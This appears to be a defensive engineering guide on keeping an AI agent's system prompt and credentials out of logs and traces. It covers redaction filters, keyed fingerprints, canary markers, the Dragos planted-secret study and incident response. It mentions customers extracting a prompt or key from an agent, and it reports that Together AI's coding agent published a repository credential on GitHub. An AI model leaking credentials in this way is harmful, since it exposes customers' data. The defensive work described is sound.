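| Debugging capture | The exact model input, including the system prompt | People who may edit that agent | One agent, for up to an hour | 2 days |
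| Version history | Each version of the prompt once | People who may edit that agent | None; it changes only on a save | As long as the agent exists, plus any period that audits require |

The conversation record covers all calls because sampling often misses rare events. If a dishonest customer sends 20 messages and the platform keeps a random 1% of messages, the chance of keeping at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Sampling is fine for measuring typical delays because any few hundred calls are enough. If the shop can't afford to store every conversation, it should keep every one where the agent requested a refund and sample the rest.

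The retention period should be longer than the time the shop needs to notice a problem. If the accounts department compares refunds with returned goods once a month, it may discover a fraud 31 days after the first conversation. A 14-day retention period would have deleted the evidence by then, while a 45-day period would leave an investigator two weeks to find the right conversations and mark them for keeping. A shop that checks refunds every week could delete its records much sooner.

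A debugging capture should turn itself off, because people forget to do it. The platform can ask the engineer for a reason, notify the agent's owner and stop recording after an hour. An hour of recording produces about 50 copies of the prompt at the refund agent's usual rate. The engineer should run the secret scanner on the prompt before starting the capture, since every copy would include any key in the prompt.

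These retention periods have to cover every place the data goes, including spreadsheets of exported traces, alert emails that quote log lines, and any backups the tracing service keeps. Before signing a contract, the shop should ask the service how soon deleted data leaves its backups and whether anything, such as a customer's rating, extends the retention period. If a rating extends retention to 400 days, the shop can store ratings in its own database and link them to traces by ID.

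## Redact prompts and secrets that telemetry still carries

Access and retention rules limit who can read a record and for how long, but they don't change what is in it. The shop's conversation record leaves out the system prompt, but it may still contain part of the prompt that the refund agent repeated in an answer, or a key that the agent passed to a tool. Redaction removes or replaces such content before a system stores it or sends it on.

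Agents often spread secrets through their own logs. *Soei* (2026) examined 45 sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent, and found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 log records from 16 of the sessions. Of these records, 654 were messages from the agent, 628 were arguments it passed to tools, and 44 were the developer's own messages. The 208 most certain matches came from five access tokens. The paper's own system filters records before storing them, and its store contained no matches. This is limited evidence that filtering works, because the system doesn't store the text of messages or commands at all.

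### One span through three filters

Suppose the platform traces a call that used version 3 of the refund prompt, the version with the payment key. The span has these attributes, shortened here:

```
agent_id                    agent_41
prompt_version              3
duration_ms                 2100
gen_ai.system_instructions  "... Approve refunds up to $200 yourself. ...
                             orders-db.shop.internal ...
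                             key pay_live_FAKE7Q2M9X4T. ..."
request_body                "{\"system\": \"... the same prompt ...\"}"
```

The second copy is there because an engineer once recorded the request body to investigate a fault. Three filters could process this span:

- A field filter removes attributes by name. This one removes `gen_ai.system_instructions`.
- A pattern filter searches every value for known key formats, as a secret scanner does, and replaces each match with a placeholder.
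- An allowlist keeps only the attributes that someone has listed. This one lists the first three.

| Content | Field filter | Pattern filter | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ID, version and duration | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Payment key | Survives in `request_body` | Removed from both copies | Removed |
| $200 rule | Survives in `request_body` | Survives in both copies | Removed |
| Host name | Survives in `request_body` | Survives in both copies | Removed |

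The field filter fails because it wasn't configured to cover the second copy. The pattern filter removes the most dangerous 21 characters but leaves nearly everything else, because a refund rule doesn't look like a credential. A pattern for dollar amounts would remove "$200", but it would also remove every refund amount that an investigator needs, and it would miss "two hundred dollars". *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) treats rules of this kind as worth stealing in their own right. It reports that other researchers' methods could recover formulas, thresholds and strategies from an agent's traces without access to the files that defined its skills.

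As in an API response, the allowlist is the safest choice, because a new attribute that nobody has listed never leaves.

A listed attribute can still contain something sensitive, so it makes sense to run a pattern filter on whatever the allowlist keeps. OpenTelemetry's *Redaction Processor* (2026) describes a component that does this. It is part of the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that receives telemetry from many services, processes it and forwards it. The component first deletes every attribute that isn't on the list, then searches the remaining values. For the refund agent, the settings could look like this:

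```
redaction:
  allowed_keys: [agent_id, prompt_version, duration_ms, error_type]
  blocked_values: ["pay_live_[A-Z0-9]{12}"]
  summary: silent
```

If the list is empty, the component removes all attributes, so a forgotten setting causes missing data and not a leak. Other settings weaken it:

- `allow_all_keys: true` turns the allowlist off. Splunk's *Redacting Sensitive Data*, a tutorial, uses this value, so a team that copies it gets only the pattern search.
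- `ignored_keys` lets the named attributes through without any check.
- `summary: debug` adds the names of the removed attributes to the span. A name such as `fraud_rule_30_dollars` would give away the rule.

By default the component also checks only text values. A card number stored as a number gets through unless someone sets `redact_all_types`.

### Who has seen the text before the filter runs

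A filter protects the prompt only from the people and systems that come after it.

| Where the filter runs | Who has already had the raw text | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In the application, before export | The application itself | A new service starts without the filter |
| In the company's collector | The application, the collector and any queue it keeps on disk, and the staff who run them | The application also writes the text somewhere else |
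| At the tracing vendor | All of these, plus the vendor's receiving servers | The company can't check what the vendor kept |

The application is the best place for the main filter. A collector with the same allowlist is a good second filter because it covers any service whose developers forgot to add one. Filtering only at the vendor is the weakest option, though it can still limit which of the vendor's staff and customers see the text and how long the vendor keeps it.

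The redaction filter has to cover every destination, including log files. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) tests agents whose gateway, the program that handles their tool calls, masks credentials on the user's screen but writes them unmasked to a log file. When someone troubleshooting later asks the agent to read the recent log, the agent repeats the credentials in its reply.

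#### Mistral's four modes

The model provider Mistral filters spans on the machine that produces them. According to Mistral's *Data redaction*, this is on by default in its SDKs and offers four choices:

- `default` searches text for known patterns, such as API tokens, email addresses, card-like numbers and IP addresses.
- `strict` removes the whole value of any attribute with a sensitive name and of any list or nested object, then searches the rest for secrets. It erases most prompts and answers.
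- `none` exports everything.
- A custom policy lets developers supply their own code.

In `default` mode, the refund span would keep the $200 rule and the host name, and possibly the payment key too if Mistral's patterns don't include that issuer's format. Even `strict` might keep most of `request_body`, because it is a plain string and its name may not count as sensitive. The shop can use a custom policy to build an allowlist:

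```
allowed = {"agent_id", "prompt_version", "duration_ms"}
configure_telemetry(
    client,
    redaction=lambda key, value: value if key in allowed else None,
)
```

Mistral's sample function removes attributes with "email" in the name and returns everything else unchanged. A developer who copied it would presumably lose the default search for secrets. Mistral warns that redaction is "a safety net, not a guarantee", because patterns miss secrets in unfamiliar formats and personal details in ordinary sentences. Mistral's *Distributed tracing* gives a retention period of 30 days, so anything the filter misses normally stays that long.

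The most serious risk is that the `redaction` argument has no effect if the customer runs its own OpenTelemetry setup. The customer, not Mistral's SDK, then supplies the exporter, the component that sends finished spans, and redaction is off unless the customer adds it. Suppose the shop starts with Mistral's standard setup in `strict` mode and later moves to its own pipeline. The line of code that sets `strict` is still there and causes no error, but the prompts are now exported without redaction. An earlier version of Mistral's *Data redaction* tells such customers to wrap their exporter in a component called `RedactingSpanExporter`. Mistral's *Send traces* describes the feature as a public preview that changes quickly, so names and defaults may differ in the installed version.

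If the shop also uses Mistral's models, Mistral receives the full prompt with every call anyway. Redacting the trace still keeps the prompt out of a searchable store that many of the shop's own engineers can open.

#### Grafana's sanitizer and guards

Grafana, which sells monitoring software, includes a sanitizer in its SDKs for observing agents. The sanitizer scans system prompts, messages, tool arguments and tool results before the application exports them, but only if a developer passes it to the client's configuration. The "On by default" label for email redaction in Grafana's table applies only once the developer has enabled the sanitizer. Even then, the sanitizer skips users' messages unless the developer opts in, so a password that a customer pastes into the chat stays in the trace.

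The sanitizer would probably miss the refund agent's key. It looks for key formats used by particular issuers, and in system prompts it also looks for assignments such as `KEY=`. The shop's payment service is not one of those issuers, and the support manager wrote "with key pay_live_..." without an equals sign. A developer would have to add a rule for the shop's key format somewhere else, such as in the collector.

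Grafana's documentation is inconsistent about whether its sanitizer scans the model's answers. One passage describes a scan of all assistant text, while another lists generated text as unscanned. A developer can check by asking a test agent to repeat a fake key and then looking for that key in the stored trace.

Grafana also offers guards, which run on its servers before each model call. A redaction guard replaces any text in the prompt, messages and tool definitions that matches the customer's patterns, and the application sends the redacted copy to the model. Unlike a telemetry filter, it can stop a forgotten key from reaching the model provider, although Grafana's servers presumably still receive the original text.

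A guard needs narrower patterns than a telemetry filter because it changes the model's input. If a guard removed dollar amounts from a prompt that still contained the $200 rule, the agent would have to decide on refunds without the limit.

### A fingerprint in place of the text

Three short values can stand in for the prompt in a trace:

```
prompt_version      3
prompt_length       6000
prompt_fingerprint  k2:7c41e09b...
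```

The version number identifies the saved text, and the length alone can reveal some faults. For example, if a template cuts off the last paragraph, the trace might show 5,412 characters where other calls show 6,000. The fingerprint shows whether two calls used exactly the same text. If the platform inserts the date or the customer's name before each call, it should compute the fingerprint before inserting them, because otherwise the fingerprint would differ between calls that use the same prompt.

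The fingerprint needs a secret key for the same reason as in a scanner's findings: with a plain hash such as SHA-256, anyone who can read traces can test guesses. Suppose a contractor has an old export of the refund prompt and knows that only the limit has changed since. The contractor can try every whole-dollar amount:

```
for limit in 1 to 1000:
    guess = text_before + limit + text_after
    if sha256(guess) == hash_in_trace:
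        print(limit)
```

A laptop can test a thousand guesses in a fraction of a second, and the match reveals the current limit. An outsider who had pieced a prompt together by chatting with the agent, and had obtained a trace, could use the same test to check whether the reconstruction was exact. Long prompts are safe from blind guessing because a single wrong character produces a completely different hash. But many prompts start from a shared template or a published example, which leaves only a few details to guess.

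HMAC, a standard way to build a keyed hash, prevents this by mixing in a secret key:

```
HMAC(key, prompt) = H( (key ⊕ opad) + H( (key ⊕ ipad) + prompt ) )
```

H is an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256, the plus sign joins two pieces of data, and ⊕ combines the padded key bit by bit with one of two fixed constants, `ipad` and `opad`. The same prompt still gives the same result, but the contractor can't test a guess without the key.

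OpenTelemetry recommends HMAC over plain hashes for values that are easy to guess, such as IP addresses, and requires a key of at least 32 bytes for HMAC-SHA256. But the longer sample configuration in the same document sets the hash function to `md5`, a plain hash, so a team shouldn't copy that line.

The platform should keep the HMAC key where people who read traces can't get it. Changing the key changes all the fingerprints, so each fingerprint should carry a label for its key, like the `k2` above. A platform that hosts several companies should give each its own key. Otherwise, two companies that use the same template would have the same fingerprint, and someone who could see both sets of traces could tell that they share a template.

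### How accurate redaction tools are

Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly cover personal data, which matters for the conversation record, but none measured how well a tool finds sensitive lines in system prompts.

*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared pattern matching with tools that use a language model to recognize names. On 100 invented résumés, patterns plus the applicant's known name caught 88.9% of 900 personal details. They missed the names of all 100 people listed as references, because no pattern matches an unknown name. The three designs with name recognition caught all 900 details. The fastest took about 13 milliseconds, compared with about nine seconds for the model call that followed, so speed is a poor reason to rely on patterns alone. But the résumés were short and all had the same layout, and the researchers expect misses on real text.

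Harder documents give much lower scores. Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *RedactionBench*, tested 35 models on 200 hand-labeled documents, most of them based on real ones. Their measure, the R-Score, is roughly this:

```
sensitive items covered / (all sensitive items + penalties)
```

A tool that fully covers nine of ten sensitive items and hides two harmless passages scores 9 / (10 + 2) = 0.75. The large general-purpose models did best, with an average of 0.71, and OpenAI's much smaller Privacy Filter scored 0.58.

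People also disagree about what to hide. In a study with 85 participants, people hid 89% of the items that the researchers considered sensitive in every context, such as API keys, but only 48% of those whose sensitivity depends on the context. The refund agent's $200 limit is of the second kind, so the shop has to decide whether to hide it and can't rely on a general-purpose tool to make that choice.

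Recall also depends on the model and how developers adapt it. *PRvL* (2025) required a tool to find the exact text and name its type, and recall ranged from 37% to 98%. The Mixtral model found 83% of personal details after one kind of training and 55% after another.

A filter can detect a secret but misjudge where it starts or ends, so it may leave the last few characters of a key or remove the words around it as well. In the source-code test in OpenAI's model card for Privacy Filter, the F1 score was 0.84 for single pieces of text but only 0.62 for whole secrets with exact boundaries. A few leftover characters rarely let anyone use a long random key, but they might reveal half of a short password.

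Filters between cooperating agents also miss many secrets. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), protected values leaked in 96.7% of cases without a filter and in 28.3% with one that redacted everything it recognized, regardless of recipient. That filter also let through only 20.5% of the information that recipients were allowed to have, though this figure deserves less weight because only ten of the 405 test scenarios contained any such information.

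#### Redaction that removes the evidence and leaves the identity

In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. They planted faults in three invented data-processing workflows, such as a filter that selected the wrong customer's records, and exported each trace in several redacted forms. A diagnostic program tried to repair the fault using only the export. A second program tried to identify which of 32 customers the request concerned.

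| Export | Correct result after repair, out of 210 faults | Customer singled out, out of 240 traces |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | 140 | 225 |
| Field filter | 140 | 221 |
| Metadata only, such as counts and settings | 115 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 |
| New pseudonyms for each run of a workflow | 210 | 0 |

The pattern and field filters removed the identifiers that would have shown a mismatch between the request and the records, but left the customer's email address in an encoded notification.

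A comparison fact gives the result of a comparison without the values compared. For the refund agent, a trace could record "order belongs to this customer: no" without either identifier. A pseudonym replaces each identifier with a code, so an engineer can see that two codes differ. When Xu and colleagues tried a second, independently written repair program, it fixed all 42 faults with pseudonyms and 39 with comparison facts. A team should therefore test the export with the tools it uses.

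The zeros in the table offer limited reassurance, because the researchers wrote the pseudonym filter for the same kinds of identifier that their attack searched for. Numbers can also identify people. An attacker who already knew how many records each customer had could pick out the right customer in 97 of the 240 traces, whichever export the researchers used. Removing seven counters stopped this attack and didn't affect the first program's repairs. The shop should check whether an unusual order count or refund amount points to one customer.

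Pseudonyms need a different key policy from prompt fingerprints. A prompt's fingerprint should stay the same across traces to connect them. For customer pseudonyms, a new key for each conversation is safer, because a pseudonym that stays the same lets someone connect all of that customer's conversations. Xu and colleagues found that traces could sometimes still be matched through other details.

### How filters let text through

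**Streamed answers.** Models usually send an answer in small pieces. If the application logs each piece separately, the payment key may arrive as `pay_live_FAK` and `E7Q2M9X4T`, and neither piece matches the pattern. Grafana doesn't yet scan streamed answers piece by piece. The simplest solution is to log only the complete answer and scan that. If the application has to log the answer as it arrives, it can hold back the last 20 characters, one fewer than the key's length, and scan them again with the next piece.

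**Encoded text** can get past the filter. In Base64, the payment key becomes `cGF5X2xpdmVfRkFLRTdRMk05WDRU`, which the key's pattern doesn't match. Searching for this string as well isn't enough, because Base64 converts text three characters at a time and the key can look different when it's encoded with the sentence around it. The filter has to decode the text first, or the allowlist has to drop the attribute.

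The `request_body` attribute stores JSON as one long string, so a field filter can't match the `system` field inside it. Grafana's *otelcol.processor.redaction* describes the same limit for logs, where the component removes unlisted fields from a log entry's body only if the body is structured data.

Pattern rules can also miss secrets in nested JSON. The Gitleaks rules that Mishra found fragile don't match a secret followed by a backslash, so they probably miss one at the end of a nested string, where `\"` follows it. They also miss secrets followed by an ampersand, which is common in web addresses. Grafana took its sanitizer's patterns from Gitleaks. Mishra didn't test Grafana's copy, so its users should test these cases themselves.

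Mistral describes its filter as checking span attributes, but secrets can also appear elsewhere in a span. OpenTelemetry libraries often record an exception as a separate event on the span, with its own message and stack trace, and the span also has a status message. A team should force an exception that contains a fake key and check all three places for it.

Credentials can also leak through printed output. Chen and colleagues attribute 73.5% of the vulnerability patterns they found in agent skills to debugging statements that print a credential. Agent frameworks capture what a program prints and add it to the model's context, so the credential can then appear in answers, later model calls and their traces. Filtering the span for the original tool call wouldn't prevent that.

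**A filter that crashes.** Programmers often write exporters so that a fault in the filter doesn't interrupt the service, and the easiest way to do that is to send the original span. Yashwant and colleagues point out the difference for their own tools. If the name-recognition model fails to load, falling back to patterns leaks some names, while skipping redaction leaks everything. A telemetry filter can fall back to a few values that never contain free text:

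```
try:
    safe = redact(span)
except any error:
    safe = { agent_id, prompt_version, duration_ms,
             redaction: "failed" }
export(safe)
```

When the redaction filter fails on a span, the error handler shouldn't log the exception's text, which may quote the span. The platform should count these failures and alert an engineer when the number rises. Otherwise, a filter that fails on every span could go unnoticed until someone needs a trace, and the quickest way to recover the missing detail would then be to turn redaction off.

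## Test for leaks with planted markers and respond to one

No one notices a forgotten route or a redaction filter that fails silently until someone looks for the prompt where it shouldn't be. A canary makes this search easy. It is a unique string or fake credential that the operator plants in the prompt, so finding it anywhere else proves a leak. Canaries are a form of detection, which NVIDIA distinguishes from prevention. They don't stop anyone from copying the prompt, but they help the operator find out sooner.

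### Plant a marker and follow it

The test needs a copy of the platform with the same logging, tracing and error tracking as the real one, because a leak through traces won't show up if tracing is off. The tester creates an agent whose prompt contains an invented word, such as `quorvintam`. A word made only of letters survives most format changes, since it has no quotation marks to escape and no hyphen where a search tool might split it. The word also shouldn't look like a credential, or a redaction filter may remove it and leave the rest of the prompt in place.

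A number after the word can identify the action, and a letter can identify the position in the prompt:

```
quorvintam01a   first save, near the start of the prompt
quorvintam01b   first save, in the middle
quorvintam01c   first save, at the end
quorvintam02a   first edit, near the start
```

If only `quorvintam02a` turns up in the database log, the tester knows that the edit leaked and that the log shortened the text. The test then goes like this:

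1. Let the editor autosave a draft, save the agent and edit it. Open it from an account that may edit it and from one that may only chat.
2. Restore an old version, clone the agent, export it and import the file.
3. Hold a short conversation, so that the prompt passes through the tracing code.
4. Force each kind of failed save and failed model call, with a new number for each.
5. Wait for the slowest copy, which is usually the nightly backup or a batch of analytics events.
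6. Search for `quorvintam` in all responses, the browser's storage, logs, traces, error reports, analytics and backups.

The tester has to restore a compressed or encrypted backup before searching it, because searching the backup file itself finds nothing. If the tracing service keeps 1% of traces, it will almost certainly drop the trace of a single test call, so the tester should raise the rate to 100% for the test. The tester should also search for the word's three possible Base64 forms.

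An empty result may only mean that the search doesn't work. Before relying on the result, the tester should write a different marker directly into each log and check that the search finds it.

### What counts as a pass

The marker should turn up in some places, so the team has to agree on them before the test. For a platform that follows the access and logging rules described earlier, the criteria could be these:

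| Place | Result that passes |
|---|---|
| Database and version history | Each version's markers, once per version |
| Reply when an editor opens the agent | The current markers |
| Reply to a save, a list request or a failed save | None |
| Any reply to the account that may only chat | None |
| Browser storage | None after the editor publishes the draft and logs out |
| Exported file | The current markers, but no stored credentials |
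| Application, gateway and database logs | None |
| Traces | None, only the prompt's version and fingerprint |
| Error reports, analytics and session recordings | None |
| Backups | Only in copies of the agent database, and gone once the stated retention period ends |

Finding a marker anywhere else should stop the release. The team can automate the checks of responses and logs and run them with every code change. Restoring a backup takes longer, so checking backups once a quarter is more realistic.

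Some operators also search the agent's answers for a planted string. Klu (2026), a vendor's glossary, rates false alarms from this method as close to zero, which is plausible because a model is unlikely to write the string unless it is copying the prompt. The search can therefore confirm prompt extraction, but it misses paraphrases and altered spellings, as Eric's test with the backslashes showed, so some extractions can go undetected.

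### A fake key that raises an alarm

The tester can search only places that the team can open. To detect copies elsewhere, the operator can plant a credential that gives access to nothing and triggers an alert when someone tries it. An Amazon Web Services (AWS) key works well because thieves routinely try such keys and AWS can log each attempt. A fake key for the shop's payments service would trigger no alert unless the payment company agreed to report attempts.

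*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers with fake AWS credentials in their settings files. Six rented cloud machines stole 53 of these credentials over six days. On August 29, one machine took 17 sets, and within ten seconds someone was trying them on Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to AI models.

An operator can use different keys to find out where a leak happened. Suppose the shop plants three:

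- One is in the prompt of an agent that nobody ever runs, so it can leak only from stored copies.
- One is in the prompt of an agent that a script calls every hour, so it also travels to the model provider.
- One is in a report that an engineer writes directly into the error tracker.

If only the key in the hourly agent's prompt triggers an alert, the leak is probably somewhere between the platform and the model.

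The secret scanner should refuse the first attempt to save such a prompt, which also tests the scanner. Security staff then have to approve an exception for that exact string. They should also exclude the string from any live checks of found keys, because the platform's own checks would otherwise set off the alarm.

A thief may not try every stolen key, so planting more keys makes an alert more likely. If a thief tries one key in ten at random, a single planted key triggers an alert 10% of the time, while 20 planted keys trigger at least one alert about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). Planted keys won't detect a competitor who only wants the prompt's wording, because that competitor won't try any of them.

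### Two million prompts with planted secrets

HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, used planted secrets on a much larger scale. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports on about two million prompts sent to AI services, each with its own canaries. The experiment is relevant to the system prompt that a platform sends with each model call, but it gives no direct evidence about leaks from saving agent configurations.

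The team sent the prompts between July and November 2026. Each contained web links and credentials, including working AWS keys for empty accounts. McDaniel (2026) stresses in *Dragos Canary Study* that each secret appeared in exactly one request. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that when someone used a secret, Dragos could look up its prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

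Many of these requests passed through several companies. A router is a service that forwards requests to other companies' models, sometimes through another router. If someone uses a planted secret, that narrows the search to the route it was sent along, but any company on that route could have read the prompt. Comparing routes narrows the search further. If someone uses secrets sent to host X through each of two routers, but not the secrets those routers sent to host Y, host X is the likely source.

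To map the routes, Dragos put an image link in each request and recorded the address of every system that fetched the image. It also sent slightly malformed requests. Each router wraps the next router's error in its own, so the returned error reveals the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

#### Three breached providers

Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, Dragos had sent the provider a couple of hundred AWS keys during a few short periods in late October, and the attacker stole every request from those periods. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the attacker tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts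 for more secrets, and tried to add users to keep access. This activity produced tens of thousands of calls to AWS.

At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention flag, which has no effect on an intruder who copies requests as they arrive. The providers were also handling real customers' requests, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

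#### Resellers and a Chinese AI lab

Other leaks happened without a break-in. One marketplace sends requests to whichever seller offers the lowest price, and some sellers turned on logging and kept the requests they received. These sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand. A planted key reached that person through a router that had been forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers.

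A Chinese AI lab opened the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Prompts sent to US companies that host the same models triggered the same visits, which suggests that the source was the lab rather than any one router. Dragos's write-up doesn't name the lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified MiniMax as the company that exposed users' data despite their opt-outs.

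### How the providers replied

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. OpenRouter also notified customers who might be affected and is adapting the canary method for regular use. Dragos found no breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has named its three providers, so the two groups may differ.

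MiniMax published a notice on November 24. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax explained that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in security logs and opened some automatically. The company switched this off on the forwarding paths it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. It found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

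One episode seems to contradict this, but it proves only that somebody stored a secret link, not how much of the prompt they stored with it. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing the link, someone posted the link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, and concluded that the person was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But a security log that kept only links would also have contained the full link, and staff investigating Dragos's report could have found it there.

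In *Security event*, the host Together AI disclosed a leak of prompts that customers had sent in June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Together had stored samples of prompts in a private repository for software testing, and that one of its AI coding agents published a credential for that repository on GitHub. An outsider then downloaded the samples, including five fake credentials that security researchers had planted. According to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, the outsider then tested secrets found in the prompts.

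### What silence from a canary means

A planted key can reveal that someone read a prompt, but not how they got it. In Together's case, only the provider could discover that the copy came from a forgotten set of test samples. Dragos likewise can't confirm how the attacker in the largest breach got in. It infers that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived, because some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before a model ran. KBY Technologies points out that this is an interpretation and not a confirmed cause.

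The experiment also can't measure how common such breaches are. The count of three is a minimum, because a thief who reads prompts without using the secrets in them leaves no trace in Dragos's records. Dividing three by two million prompts wouldn't give a meaningful rate, since one breached provider can expose thousands of prompts at once.

A visit to a planted link is weaker evidence of a leak than the use of a planted key, because security software opens links automatically, as MiniMax's did, while nobody has a legitimate reason to try an unfamiliar AWS key. The shop should treat any use of a planted key as an incident, as Dragos advises, after a quick check that its own scanner didn't cause the alert. It should investigate a visit to a link, but may not need to replace every credential that night.

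The longer a team watches its planted markers without seeing any activity, the stronger the evidence that nothing leaked. Visits to the lab's test links came 40 to 130 hours after the requests, according to the Korean news article *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026). One large US provider was still visiting a link more than two months after a single request. A team that stopped watching after a day would have recorded a pass in both cases.

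The search for the marker word has similar gaps. It covers only the places on the tester's list, which is unlikely to include a set of samples that a colleague copied for another project. It also covers only the actions the tester thought of. A clean result means that these actions left no readable copy in these places during the test. The test is still useful because it would have found most of the leaks described in earlier sections, such as the prompts in Open WebUI's model list, on the first attempt.

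### Respond in the right order

An engineer who finds a live key in a log will probably want to delete the log line first. This feels like stopping the leak, but the key still works, and anyone who has already copied it can keep using it. The deletion also destroys the best evidence of what leaked and when, and it doesn't touch the copies in alert emails, exports and backups. It is better to work in this order:

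1. Revoke and replace every exposed key. Put the new key in a secrets store. Then look for anything a thief may have created with the old key. The attackers in Dragos's experiment tried to add users, and those would keep working after the owner had revoked the key.
2. Find out who had access and since when. Export the leaked record, the list of people who could read it, and the logs of the key's use before any of them expire. Keep these in a restricted place and replace the key in them with a fingerprint.
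3. Close the route. Change the setting or code that made the copy, then repeat the canary test for that action.
4. Delete the remaining copies, including those at outside vendors. Ask each vendor when the data will leave its backups.
5. Check the rules that relied on secrecy. The rest of the prompt leaked along with the key, and nobody can revoke a sentence. If knowing a limit helps a dishonest customer, change the limit or enforce it in code.
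6. Notify the people affected, and any customers, regulators or insurers that the law or a contract requires.

Notification is the last step because the team must first find out what happened, but someone should check the reporting deadlines on the first day. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation can require a company to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.

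An engineer doesn't need proof of misuse before revoking a key. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed, and to revoke whatever had leaked. Replacing a key unnecessarily takes an engineer about an hour, while thieves tried hrbrmstr's fake keys within seconds.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack on November 8, 2026 that involved stored agents as well as model calls. An intruder used a flaw in SGLang, a program for running models, to enter the company's infrastructure and retrieve the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents on an older system. Two customers' API keys were in logs. NEAR AI revoked those keys, fixed the flaw and published its report a day after the attack. The owners of the 18 agents should also consider what any system prompts in those settings revealed.

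Deleting copies too early can also make an honest account hard to verify. MiniMax had a good reason to remove customers' links from its logs, but unless it kept a sealed copy, outside investigators can no longer check its statement that the logs contained only links and network addresses.

### A payment key found after 40 days

In the refund agent example, the support manager saved version 3 with the payment key in it. The platform stored the prompt, but the usage event that followed timed out, and the error tracker recorded the exception together with the function's local variables. A week later, the manager removed the key in version 9, but nobody revoked it. On day 40, an engineer looking into an unrelated fault opened the old error report and saw the key.

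| Step | What the team does | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the key | Creates a new key for the refund service, revokes the old one and confirms that the payments service now refuses it | A nightly accounting script also used the old key and needs a new one of its own |
| Establish access | Exports the error report, the tracker's access list and the payments service's log | 14 engineers, two contractors and the tracker's vendor could read the report |
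| Close the route | Switches off the capture of local variables in the save service, then forces the same timeout with a new marker | The marker doesn't appear in the tracker |
| Delete copies | Removes the report and the alert emails that quoted it, and clears the key from versions 3 to 8 | The vendor's backups will contain the report for another 35 days |
| Check secrecy | Reviews the rest of version 3 | The refund service now enforces the $200 limit, and the database server rejects connections from outside |
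| Notify | Asks a lawyer and the payment company what they require | The answer depends on a gap in the logs |

The payments service keeps its log for 30 days, so on day 40 the log covers only days 10 to 40. It shows only the accounting script's nightly calls. It can't show whether anyone used the key during the first ten days, and each further day of delay would have added a day to that gap. The accounts department can fill part of this gap by matching every payout from those ten days to a refund request, but that won't catch anyone who only used the key to look up customers' payments. The team should ask the payment company whether it has older records, and tell the lawyer if it doesn't.

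Besides the error tracker, the team should check the provider's stored responses and the shop's conversation records. Versions 3 to 8 were live for a week, so about 8,400 model calls sent the key to the provider. If the provider deletes stored responses after 30 days, the last ones should have expired on day 37, and the team can confirm this by trying to retrieve one. A customer could also have persuaded the agent to reveal the key. The shop keeps conversation records for 45 days, so the earliest ones will be deleted in five days. Someone should suspend their deletion that morning and search the agent's answers for the key.

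Removing the key from the old versions changes their fingerprints, which would look like tampering, so the team should record the reason and the new fingerprints in the version history. The team can't edit the vendor's backups, but the copies of the key in them are harmless because the payments service now rejects that key. If anyone restores one of the shop's own backups from that period, the platform should scan it for secrets again before using it.
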